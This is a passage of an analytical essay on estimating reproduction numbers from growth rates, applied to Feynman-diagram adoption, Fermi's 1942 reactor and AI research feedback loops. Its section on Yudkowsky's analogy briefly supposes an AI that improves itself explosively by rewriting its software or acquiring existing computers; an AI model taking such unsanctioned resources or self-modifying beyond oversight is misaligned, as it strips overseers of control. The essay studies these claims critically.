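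The generation interval is again the problem. In the SIR model, R is the rate at which an adopter wins over others, multiplied by the number of years the adopter keeps doing so. The best fit for the United States has a rate of 0.53 per year and a duration of about 22 years, so R is 12. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the high values of R to these long durations rather than to unusually fast adoption. But they had only six years of American data, too few to measure how long a physicist keeps spreading an idea. In the best SEI and SEIZ fits for the United States, the rate at which people stop using the diagrams is 0.025 per year, the lowest value the team allowed. Halving that rate and leaving everything else unchanged would roughly double R.

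It is also unclear who the parent of each adoption was. Team member David Kaiser, a historian of physics, had reconstructed the contacts between American and British physicists from letters, preprints and interviews, and he and two colleagues studied Japan and the Soviet Union in a similar way. Almost every adopter had dealt repeatedly with other adopters before using the diagrams in research. The team knew of only one case in which a few physicists had learned the method from articles or textbooks alone. The SEIZ model, which fits the American data best, allows for repeated contact by letting adopters speed up the training of people who are already learning. This doesn't affect R, because the formula describes the very start of the spread, when adopters are so rare that a learner is unlikely to meet a second one. The formula therefore counts each adoption as the offspring of the first contact,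 even if other colleagues finished the training.

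## A nuclear reactor, where fast and slow generations mix

Physicists have measured the generation intervals of a nuclear chain reaction in the laboratory, unlike those for the spread of Feynman diagrams. Reactors are the chain reaction that writers on AI mention most often, and their operators routinely calculate the reproduction number from the growth rate.

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fission releases two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape or are absorbed by other materials, and some split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces after these losses, so it is the reactor's reproduction number, R. When k is 1, the reactor is "critical" and its power stays level.

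### Prompt and delayed neutrons

More than 99% of the new neutrons, called prompt neutrons, are released at the instant of fission. Their generation interval is the time the parent neutron travels before it splits a nucleus. Garland's *Reactor Physics* gives a range of about 10 microseconds to 1 millisecond, depending on the reactor. A training text for Canada's CANDU reactors, available on nuceng.ca (2004), gives 1 millisecond.

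The other 0.65% are delayed neutrons, which unstable fragments of the split nucleus release only when they decay. Garland sorts the fragments into six groups by half-life. The last column below is the average of exp(−rτ) over each group's delays. It uses r = 0.0093 per second, the growth rate derived later for the first reactor.

| Half-life of the fragments | Share of delayed neutrons | Average of exp(−rτ) |
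|---|---|---|
| 54.5 s | 3.8% | 0.58 |
| 21.8 s | 21.3% | 0.77 |
| 6.0 s | 18.8% | 0.93 |
| 2.2 s | 40.7% | 0.97 |
| 0.5 s | 12.8% | 0.99 |
| 0.2 s | 2.6% | 1.00 |

The average delay is about 12.7 seconds, so the mean generation interval over all neutrons, prompt and delayed, is 0.001 + 0.0065 × 12.7, or about 0.084 seconds. Only one neutron in 154 is delayed, but the delays make up 99% of the mean. The standard deviation of the intervals is about 2.5 seconds, so the dispersion κ is about 860, whereas the COVID-19 teams assumed values between 0 and 1.

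### The equation for a mixture

With two kinds of offspring, the average in the Euler–Lotka equation splits into two parts, each weighted by its share. If β is the delayed share,

1/k = (1 − β) × (prompt term) + β × (delayed term)

Each term is the average of exp(−rτ) over that kind of neutron's generation intervals. If the parent's travel time has an exponential distribution with mean ℓ, the prompt term is 1/(1 + rℓ), as in the SIR model. A delayed neutron's interval is the parent's travel time plus the fragment's delay, so the delayed term is the prompt term multiplied by the average of exp(−rτ) over the delays. A group of fragments that decays at rate λᵢ contributes λᵢ/(λᵢ + r) to that average.

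Reactor engineers write the same relation in terms of reactivity, ρ = 1 − 1/k. If βᵢ is group i's share of all neutrons, substituting the two terms and rearranging gives

ρ = rℓ/(1 + rℓ) + [1/(1 + rℓ)] × Σ βᵢr/(r + λᵢ)

This is the inhour equation, which Garland derives from differential equations for the neutrons and the fragments. According to *Reactor Period*, the name comes from "inverse hour", a unit equal to the reactivity at which the number of neutrons grows by a factor of e (about 2.718) in one hour. With Garland's data, that reactivity corresponds to a k of about 1.000023.

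Reactivity is the same quantity as an epidemiologist's 1 − 1/R, the share of transmission that must be prevented to stop an epidemic from growing. In a reactor with a reactivity of 0.06%, the chain reaction stops growing if another 0.06% of the neutrons are absorbed.

Like epidemiologists, operators use the equation starting from the growth rate. They time the rise in power, calculate r and use it to find the reactivity. From this they can work out how much a control rod changes reactivity at each position. When power is not rising steadily, they can use what Garland calls the inverse method, which calculates reactivity from the whole record of past power. Epidemiologists do much the same with the renewal equation.

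### Fermi's pile of 1942

A team led by the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first reactor, in Chicago, by stacking lumps of uranium and uranium oxide in graphite. They controlled it with strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, reports that k was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium removed.

If r is 0.0093 per second and the prompt interval is 0.001 seconds, the prompt term is 0.99999 and the delayed term is 0.909. Then 1/k is 0.9935 × 0.99999 + 0.0065 × 0.909, or 0.9994, which gives the required k of 1.0006. A different prompt interval would hardly change the result. At this growth rate, the number of neutrons grows by a factor of e in about 108 seconds and doubles in about 75.

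Yudkowsky, whose comparison with AI comes below, writes that the pile doubled every two minutes. Fermi's report states that the intensity rose by roughly "a factor of 2 every minute" and that the relaxation time, the time to grow by a factor of e, was about two minutes. Reactor engineers also usually quote the relaxation time, which they call the "reactor period" (Integrated Publishing, *Reactor Period*). The inhour equation can be used to check which reading fits the reported k.

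| Reading | r (per second) | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every minute | 0.0116 | 1.0007 |
| Grows by a factor of e every two minutes | 0.0083 | 1.00055 |
| Doubles every two minutes | 0.0058 | 1.0004 |

Fermi's two figures lie on either side of 1.0006 and agree with it to within rounding. The two minutes is therefore an e-folding time, and the doubling time was between 60 and 83 seconds. Over 28 minutes of steady growth, a pile grows about 1.2 million-fold if two minutes is its e-folding time, but about 16,000-fold if two minutes is its doubling time.

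Nave, in *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, explains that k and the generation time together determine the doubling time. At a k of 1.0006, doubling takes ln 2/ln 1.0006, or about 1,155 generations. If each generation lasted 0.001 seconds, as it would without any delays, the pile's doubling time would have been about 1.2 seconds instead of 75.

The delayed neutrons are also easy to miss. Someone who recorded every neutron's offspring for only a hundredth of a second would find over 99% of them, and might conclude that all intervals were about 0.001 seconds long. They would then calculate a k of 1.00001 from the growth rate of 0.0093 per second. The excess over 1 would be about 65 times too small.

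With the correct mean interval, the formula exp(rT) gives 1.0008. This is closer but still inaccurate, and it is again an upper limit. Lecture notes from BYU give a shortcut, based on the mean, that is valid when k − 1 is far smaller than β. For Fermi's pile, the shortcut predicts an e-folding time of almost 140 seconds, compared with 108 from the full equation. The gamma formula gives 1.0006 despite the huge dispersion.

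The growth rate can be used to infer k only after it has settled. If operators suddenly raise k from 1 to 1.0006, power jumps by about 10% within a fraction of a second, because the prompt neutrons respond at once while the fragments are still decaying at their old rate. Growth becomes steady only after other components of the power have died away, and the slowest of these takes about 70 seconds to shrink by a factor of e. Power can also rise for a while when k is below 1, because uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit, adding neutrons from outside the chain. Fermi notes that the intensity took a long time to level off when k was just below 1.

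### When the fast neutrons are enough on their own

The type reproduction number, which the two-sex example used to count women only, explains why so few delayed neutrons can slow the whole pile. At a k of 1.0006, each neutron has 0.9941 prompt offspring on average. A chain of prompt neutrons alone therefore dies out, after about 170 neutrons on average. Those 170 neutrons also leave behind fragments that release about 1.10 delayed neutrons, and each of these starts a new chain. The formula is

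delayed neutrons per delayed neutron = kβ/(1 − k(1 − β))

So if every neutron counts as an offspring, the pile's reproduction number is 1.0006 and the mean generation interval is 0.084 seconds. If only delayed neutrons count, the reproduction number is 1.10 and the mean interval is about 13 seconds.

If k(1 − β) reaches 1, the denominator is zero. Prompt chains then no longer die out, and the reactor is "prompt critical". The table shows how growth changes as k(1 − β) approaches and passes 1, again with a prompt interval of 0.001 seconds.

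| k | Prompt offspring per neutron | Doubling time | Doubling time without the delayed neutrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 0.9941 | 75 s | dies out |
| 1.003 | 0.9965 | 5 s | dies out |
| 1.0065 | 1.0000 | 0.6 s | level |
| 1.01 | 1.0034 | 0.17 s | 0.20 s |
| 1.02 | 1.0134 | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |

The growth rate rises smoothly but very steeply with k. Between the first row and the third, k rises by about 0.6% and the growth rate rises about 130-fold. Garland warns that a physical control system could not react fast enough to manage a reactor that is critical on prompt neutrons alone. But when k was near 1, Fermi found it easy to hold the power steady by hand. With one of the control strips a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours.

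The same holds for any population with fast and slow offspring. As long as the fast offspring alone have a reproduction number below 1, the slow ones limit the growth rate, however rare they are. The slow ones still contribute just past that threshold, as the row for 1.01 shows, but they have little effect once the fast offspring exceed 1 by a clear margin. If a share s of the offspring is slow, the threshold is at R = 1/(1 − s), which is 1.0065 for a reactor and would be 2 if half the offspring were slow.

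### Yudkowsky's use of the pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared self-improving AI to Fermi's pile in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how abruptly AI might change the world. In his post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he argues that a regular cycle can still produce a sudden change, because a pile with a k of 0.9994 behaves very differently from one with a k of 1.0006. He calls the comparison inexact because a programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and because there is no common unit for counting discoveries. Even so, he suggests asking what an AI's average multiplication factor would be.

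Some readers were unconvinced. One commenter replied that Hanson had no reason to dispute the story, and that Fermi had predicted the critical layer from a precise theory. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had not yet produced a model to quantify his own prediction.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes more use of prompt and delayed neutrons, though it says in a footnote that it intends no argument by analogy. It describes three scenarios for an AI that uses its abilities to improve itself. If k is below 1, the gains run out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. If "prompt k" is far above 1, the AI improves explosively, because it can rewrite its software or acquire existing computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

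Yudkowsky also says that a pile with a k of 1.0006 for prompt neutrons would double every tenth of a second. That requires a prompt interval of about 0.09 milliseconds, which some reactors have. With the CANDU figure of 0.001 seconds, doubling would take 1.2 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds once the additional delayed neutrons are included. The pile would still have been dangerously fast, as he says.

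*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, repeats the two-minute doubling time and stresses how narrow the 0.65% margin was. It argues that the experiment was safe only because Fermi understood the reaction in advance, and that nobody has that kind of understanding of AI.

Part of that understanding was knowledge of the generation intervals. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* quotes a May 1942 report in which three physicists describe measuring the delayed neutrons with a cyclotron, more than six months before the pile first ran. They did not have to infer the delays from the growth that the delays were supposed to explain. The half-lives also stay the same however fast the reactor runs. Nobody has comparable measurements for AI, and a more capable AI might shorten its own generations.

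The speed of growth depends on the interval between generations as well as on k. Any constant k above 1 produces exponential growth, so the world economy's roughly exponential growth does not show that its k is slightly above 1. Yudkowsky makes that inference in arguing for the middle scenario. A savings account that pays 2% a year has a k of 1.02 per year, well above that of Fermi's pile, yet takes 35 years to double. The explosive scenario combines two separate assumptions, that each improvement leads to many more and that it does so quickly.

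Pesce (2026), in *Delayed Neutrons*, draws a more hopeful lesson from the reactor, arguing that delays keep AI's self-improvement slow enough for human institutions to govern, although those delays are eroding. Whether the comparison holds depends on which improvements have to wait. A delay that affects every improvement lengthens every generation. If some improvements avoid the delay, it slows growth only while those improvements have a reproduction number below 1 on their own.

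## What could count as offspring and generation in AI research

To infer R for AI research from a growth rate, one must first choose what counts as an offspring and how long a generation lasts. AI research has no unit as obvious as the neutron in a reactor. Almost every neutron there has one parent and behaves much as that parent did, so physicists never had to argue about what k counts.

### Four candidates for offspring

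Offspring must meet three conditions for the Euler–Lotka equation to apply. They must be countable, because R is a number of offspring per individual. Each must have a single parent, or it will be counted in several parents' totals. They must also go on to produce, on average, as many offspring as their parents did and at the same ages, because the equation uses one infection kernel for every generation.

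| Candidate offspring | Can it be counted? | Does it have one parent? | Does it resemble its parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor model | Yes | Rarely | No, developers want it to be better |
| Adopted algorithmic improvement | Yes, but sizes vary enormously | Rarely | No, it is one stage of a cycle |
| Unit of research labour | Only after adjusting for quality | No | Roughly |
| Point on a capability index | Yes, by convention | No | Probably not |

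Counting successor models as offspring would track the number of models rather than their improvement, although successors seem the most natural choice and releases are easy to count. Suppose a dairy farmer replaces each of 100 cows with one daughter that gives 2% more milk. The herd's R is 1, although its milk production rises by 2% per generation. A company that replaces each flagship model with one successor also has an R of 1, however fast its models improve.

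Ord's paper on intelligence explosions follows the milk instead of the cows. It relates the doubling time D to the generation time T and to the capability A of successive systems:

D = T / log₂(new A / old A)

Rearranging this gives new A / old A = 2^(T/D), which equals exp(rT), the formula for R when all generation intervals are equal. Here, though, the result measures how much better one offspring is, not the number of offspring.

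Models also have several parents. Epoch AI, a research group, lists the models that have set records on its capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. OpenAI's o1 set a record in December 2024, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 on 16 April 2025. o3 set its record only 16 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, far too soon to be its offspring, but the two companies' models are still related. Burtsev points out that AI developers watch their competitors, exchange scientific information, reuse software and recruit from the same pool of people, so an advance at one company can speed up research at another.

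An algorithmic improvement is a change of method that lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Counting improvements would treat trivial and important ones alike. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the example of a routine that already runs at 50% efficiency and can at best become twice as fast, whereas some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. The parentage of improvements is also unknown. Among other figures, they would like AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces.

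A faster training method discovers nothing by itself, but it makes a model cheaper or more capable, and that model may help to find the next improvement. An improvement therefore doesn't resemble its immediate parent, and it leads to another improvement indirectly, as an infected mosquito leads to another infected mosquito by infecting a person. Some improvements also leave no descendants. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help to find better algorithms from broad ones useful in the wider economy, and only the narrow ones feed back into AI research.

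Another difficulty is that a good method can keep helping researchers indefinitely, whereas an infected person stops infecting others when they recover or die. If an improvement contributes at a constant rate until something replaces it, its R is 1 + rT, where T is its average useful life. If nothing ever replaces it, the formula gives no finite R. Bettencourt and colleagues had the same problem with Feynman diagrams, where R depended on how many years a physicist kept spreading the idea.

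A unit of research labour, such as one researcher's work for a year, looks more promising. Ord explains that the amount of AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it. If AI researchers double that efficiency, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. The new labour is much like the old, and its quantity can grow, not only its quality. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop of this kind, in which a higher score on Epoch AI's index gives a company more research labour, which adds to its total research effort and raises the score again. One generation of labour would be a full turn of this loop.

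However, Davidson has to adjust the labour for quality, and there is no agreed way to decide how many mediocre researchers equal one excellent one. Labour also fails the single-parent test. Suppose a person thinks of an experiment and an AI system writes the code, and neither could have managed alone. Removing either would lose the whole result, so each gets full credit for it, and adding up everyone's offspring counts the result twice.

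Lotka avoided this problem by following only mothers and daughters. An AI company could likewise follow only AI labour and treat human researchers as part of the surroundings. Cunningham and colleagues instead combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort, and weight the growth of each input by its share of spending. They found no data on how much computing power companies spend on running AI researchers. They also say that an attempt to estimate how far human labour can substitute for experiments was inconclusive.

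The remaining candidate for offspring is one point on a capability index. Points are easy to count once someone has defined the index, but the same research usually contributes to many points at once, and new chips and data contribute to them too. Points also differ in how much they speed up further research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, there is ample evidence that the gain in research productivity from each extra point has been increasing recently.

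### Loops that take seconds, months or decades

Each candidate needs a matching generation interval, and Ord finds that these range from seconds to decades. Rewriting a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work, can take seconds. Designing a better process for pretraining, the first stage of training, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. The longest interval is roughly a hundred million times the shortest. The mean generation interval of hepatitis C is only about 2,600 times that of influenza, and even that difference is too large to use one disease's interval for the other.

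All these loops run at once, so AI research has a mixture of fast and slow generations, as a nuclear reactor does. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may improve for a while, but the underlying model stays the same.

The interval also depends on whether developers have to train a model again from scratch. Ord's list of possible loops includes AI systems that find ways to fine-tune their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and such a loop can skip pretraining. But a more efficient method of pretraining helps only once somebody trains a new model with it. Suppose a company starts a pretraining run every six months and each run lasts three months. An improvement that researchers find just before a run starts is in use three months later, while one they find just after the start has to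 wait nine months. All the improvements in a run also come into use on the same day, much as the fifty wedding guests all caught a disease together, so progress will come in steps that can distort a growth rate measured over a short period.

The final training run may also be a small part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for training that did not directly affect the models it released. This is a share of computing power, not time, but it suggests that the length of a training run would be a poor substitute for the generation interval.

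Burtsev's delay covers the whole cycle from an improvement in capability to its return as greater research productivity, including the time needed to evaluate, train and deploy the successor. Outsiders can't observe the start or end of this delay. They see release dates, which are more like the onset of symptoms than like infection, because a company can use a model for its own research before releasing it. If this period of internal use has the same average length for successive models, the mean interval between releases still equals the mean generation interval, as with serial intervals in epidemics.

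It is also unclear which releases to compare. In Epoch AI's list, the four records from September 2024 to mid-April 2025 are 96, 104 and 16 days apart, an average of 72 days. Among OpenAI's larger models alone, the interval from o1 to o3 is 120 days. Neither figure shows whether the developers started each model from scratch or built it on an earlier one.

Dates of outside evaluations are even less reliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records when METR added results for new models. METR added results for five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in April 2026, at intervals of 105, 77, 16 and 49 days. METR usually takes at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some models, so the 16-day gap may reflect METR's schedule more than OpenAI's. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they know only the dates when cases were reported.

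Some loops have no separate generations to time. Ord notes that doubling time is defined for a continuous process but generation time is not. An epidemic's generations overlap, but each case has a date of infection. If a company's engineers use AI to make small daily improvements to its software, and these make the AI slightly more useful each day, there may be no date on which one generation gave rise to the next.

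### What a 13-fold annual change implies

The falling cost of AI is one concrete series to try. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold per year. They tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question.

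We can use the number of questions that one dollar pays for at a fixed score as the quantity that grows. If that number rises 13-fold per year, r is ln 13, or about 2.56 per year, and the doubling time is about 99 days. The table converts this growth rate into R for a range of generation intervals. The last column assumes exponentially distributed intervals, which also describe an improvement that contributes at a constant rate until something replaces it.

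| Mean generation interval | R if all intervals are equal | R if intervals are exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 3 months | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 13 | 3.6 |
| 2 years | 169 | 6.1 |

Depending on the generation interval, R could be almost anything above 1. The 72-day average between Epoch AI's records gives an R of 1.7, and the 120 days from o1 to o3 give 2.3. By the rule 1 − 1/R, preventing 5% of reproduction would stop the growth if the interval were one week, but it would take more than 99% if the interval were two years and all generations were the same length.

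For a lithography loop of ten years, the equal-interval formula gives an R of about 138 billion. That number is meaningless because the formula applies only to steady growth, and nobody has observed steady growth for a full ten years. Roodman and Bye's evidence covers only about five years.

The growth rate is also uncertain. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 7- to 10-fold per year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold, and cites earlier estimates from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the benchmark and performance level. If every generation interval were six months, R would be 2.2 to 3.2 for a fall of 5- to 10-fold, and 1.8 to 32 for the wider range.

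The growth rate r also changes over time for any one level of performance. Roodman and Bye report that the cost falls at a rate of 75-fold per year when a model first reaches a given score, but at only 4.7-fold per year two years later. With a six-month generation interval, R would drop from 8.7 to 2.2. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability at first, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, part of the drop in R comes from changes in pricing rather than in how well AI improves AI.

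### The answer depends on the scale

Analysts who agreed on an interval could still infer different values of R, because capability has no natural scale. Suppose one analyst measures progress by A, the number of questions per dollar, and another uses Aᵖ. If A grows at rate r, Aᵖ grows at rate pr. If every generation interval has the same length T, the first analyst gets R = exp(rT) and the second gets exp(prT), which is Rᵖ.

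| Quantity measured | R for six-month intervals | Share of reproduction to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of A | 1.9 | 47% |
| A | 3.6 | 72% |
| A squared | 13 | 92% |

The AI systems are the same in every row. If the intervals vary, R still depends on p but does not become exactly Rᵖ. With exponentially distributed intervals, for example, the three values of R are 1.6, 2.3 and 3.6.

Epidemiologists don't face this choice, because case counts can be added. Two outbreaks of 100 cases make 200 cases in total. Squared counts can't be combined this way, since the squares of the two counts sum to 20,000, while the square of 200 is 40,000. The renewal equation adds up the offspring of separate individuals, so it needs a quantity that can be added as case counts can.

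Measures of AI capability often can't be added together the way counts of infections can. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task. Likewise, two AI systems that each have a two-hour horizon do not have a combined horizon of four hours.

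The problem is worse if someone uses a logarithmic scale, as chess players do. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten, so a program that gains 100 points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by 1.78 each year. If a generation lasts one year, R is 1.78 when measured by the odds. If each Elo point is instead counted as an offspring, the program produces a constant 100 offspring every year, so R is 1 whatever the generation interval.

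The same reasoning applies to the cost series. If every algorithmic improvement made AI 1% more efficient, a 13-fold change would take about 258 improvements. Repeating that change every year would take about 258 improvements a year, or five a week, and that rate would not have to grow. R would then be 1 when counted in improvements, even though it is 3.6 when counted in questions per dollar with six-month intervals. Burtsev's measure of capability is a logarithm of cost, averaged over a fixed set of tasks. On that scale, a yearly 13-fold fall in the cost of every task adds 2.56 units each year.

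Epoch AI's index behaves like the Elo rating. Since September 2024, the best score has risen linearly by about 14 points per year. If each point counted as one offspring, AI research would have an R of 1.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, in the way that each degree Celsius is the same amount hotter than the last. A growth rate needs a true zero as well as equal steps. A count of infections has a true zero, but the Celsius scale does not, so water that warms from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius has not become twice as hot. Epoch AI's index also lacks one. Between o1-mini and o3, the index rose from 136.64 to 147.06, an increase of 7.6%. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the same progress would have been an increase of 28%.

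METR's time horizon does have a natural zero, and it has grown roughly exponentially. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks with a larger one, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The table shows R for several measures, assuming that every generation interval is six months. It includes the lowest and highest estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list for algorithmic efficiency, the capability that developers get from a given amount of training computation. The lowest covers only pretraining at small scale, and the highest covers the whole process.

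| Measure of progress | Growth | R for six-month intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per dollar | 13-fold per year | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, highest estimate | 10-fold per year | 3.2 |
| Time horizon, newer tasks | doubles every 131 days | 2.6 |
| Time horizon, older tasks | doubles every 165 days | 2.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, lowest estimate | 1.5-fold per year | 1.2 |
| Points on Epoch AI's index | 14 points per year | 1 |

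These measures do not all describe the same thing, so some disagreement is natural. But nothing in the Euler–Lotka equation identifies the right one.

A time horizon also need not be a simple power of some truer measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI improved steadily on Fithian's scale of difficulty, its time horizon would therefore grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that. An analyst who estimated R from the horizon would see R rise and fall even though the feedback loop had not changed.

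Ord raises another concern about time horizons, which he compares to the average time a machine runs before it fails. Near perfect reliability, a small rise in a machine's success rate can greatly increase the average number of tasks between failures. For example, a rise from 99% to 99.9% increases that number from 100 to 1,000. An AI system with an infinite time horizon would complete every task of the kind METR uses, but Ord points out that it might still lack human abilities that those tasks do not test, such as creativity.

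In epidemics, R is above 1 when cases are rising, even after a change of scale. An R above 1 is much less informative for AI, because many of these series only record the best result so far. A record score can't fall, and neither can the number of questions that the cheapest method so far answers per dollar. An epidemiologist who tracked the total number of people ever infected would have the same problem, since this total never falls, even when an epidemic is dying out. Any R inferred from a record is therefore at least 1, whether or not AI has contributed to the progress.

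### Would a fixed convention help?

Malaria researchers can use two reproduction numbers as long as they state which one they mean. AI researchers could also agree to use, say, questions per dollar and a generation interval of six months. The resulting R might have no meaning beyond that convention, but they could compare it between companies and track it over time. Replacing A with Aᵖ, for any positive p, would change each R to Rᵖ and leave the results in the same order.

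For such comparisons, errors in the level of a measure matter less than errors in its trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. A plausible systematic error could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With six-month intervals, a change of 10% would put R between about 2.4 and 2.9. Epidemiologists have the same advantage when they miss a constant share of infections. The analysis could not rule out one error that does affect the trend. If METR hired more skilled people to time the harder tasks, it would have underestimated the lengths of hard tasks more than those of easy ones.

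A convention also has to last, but AI benchmarks become outdated quickly. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Epoch AI switched its capability index to a new statistical method in November 2026 (*Our latest work*). Analysts can recalculate old results after such a change, as METR did for many models when it changed its tasks, but this may change the R for past years.

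The more basic weakness is that fixing the interval makes R a restatement of the growth rate, r. With an interval of one year, R for questions per dollar is 13, the same 13-fold annual change that Roodman and Bye reported. With an interval of six months, it is the square root of 13. An analyst who knows either r or R can calculate the other without learning anything about AI research. In an epidemic, R adds information because the generation interval comes from separate observations of who infected whom.

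None of the writers on feedback in AI research discussed here has inferred an R from a growth rate and a measured generation interval. Ord analyses how generation times affect growth but does not estimate R. Burtsev defines his reproduction number by the strength of the feedback and the increasing difficulty of research, not by a growth rate. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that contains no generation time. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is a ratio of speeds, not an R of 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range for that ratio as roughly 1.3 to 3.

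Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. These reports would supply the missing observations for at least two loops. Companies may not want to publish such details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster.

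## Growth that comes from outside the loop

Even if AI companies published their generation times, an R calculated from the pace of progress would probably be too high, because extra chips and staff produce some of that progress. Epidemiologists have the same problem when infected travellers keep arriving, because the Euler–Lotka equation counts them as people infected by local cases.

Take the outbreak with 100 new cases on day 0, 200 on day 6 and 400 on day 12, and suppose again that every generation interval is 6 days. If all transmission is local, R is 2. Suppose instead that three quarters of the new cases are travellers and, for simplicity, that they catch the disease on the day they arrive.

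| Day | Infected travellers | Local infections | All new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| 6 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 12 | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The 200 cases on day 6 infected only 100 people on day 12, so R is 0.5. Cases double every 6 days only because the number of infected travellers also doubles every 6 days. If the border closed after day 12, that day's 400 cases would infect 200 people, who would infect 100, and the outbreak would die out. A health department that believed R was 2 would instead try to prevent half of all local transmission.

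Leaving the travellers out of the count doesn't help. Local infections also double every 6 days, from 25 to 50 to 100, so the formula still gives 2.

### The renewal equation with imported cases

Suppose that infected travellers arrive at a rate of c exp(μt) per day, so their number grows at rate μ. The renewal equation gains a term for them:

i(t) = c exp(μt) + R ∫ i(t − τ) g(τ) dτ

Now suppose that the total settles into growth at the same rate, so that i(t) = i₀ exp(μt). Substituting this and dividing by exp(μt) gives

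i₀ = c + i₀ R M(−μ)

and therefore

i₀ = c/(1 − R M(−μ))

Here M(−μ) is the average of exp(−μτ) over the generation intervals, as before. The solution makes sense only if R M(−μ) is below 1, which is true whenever imports grow faster than the local epidemic would grow by itself. Then the descendants of the outbreak's first cases multiply more slowly than the imports and become a negligible part of the total.

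The whole epidemic then grows at rate μ, and an epidemiologist who puts that rate into the Euler–Lotka equation gets 1/M(−μ), which is above 1 for any positive μ and does not depend on R. If the local epidemic would grow faster than the imports on its own, it eventually outgrows them and the equation gives the right R. So once the growth rate has settled, imports can make the inferred R too high but not too low.

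To correct the estimate, let s be the share of new cases whose infector was inside the population. Local infections make up R M(−μ) of the total, so s = R M(−μ), and

R = s × 1/M(−μ) = s × (inferred R)

In the table, s is a quarter, which gives 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

The correction assumes that travellers infect as many people as local cases do, and on the same schedule. If the travellers all went straight into quarantine and infected nobody, the 50 local cases of day 6 would have caused all 100 local infections of day 12, and R among local people would be 2 after all. Many places came close to this during the COVID-19 pandemic. *EpiRegress* estimates that the average imported case caused only 0.02 to 0.10 local cases in New South Wales, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan, presumably because of border controls. When imports were a large share of cases, two standard methods gave an R below 1 if they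 treated imported and local cases alike, and above 1 if they ignored imported cases.

### New Zealand's influenza epidemic of 2009

Epidemiologists usually classify a case as imported if the person was abroad shortly before falling ill. They then count that person as a possible source of later cases, but don't attribute the person's own infection to an earlier local case. Sometimes nobody knows who travelled. *Predicting increases in COVID-19 incidence to identify locations for targeted testing*, which covers counties in West Virginia, therefore predicts each day's cases from local transmission and attributes any large excess to imports.

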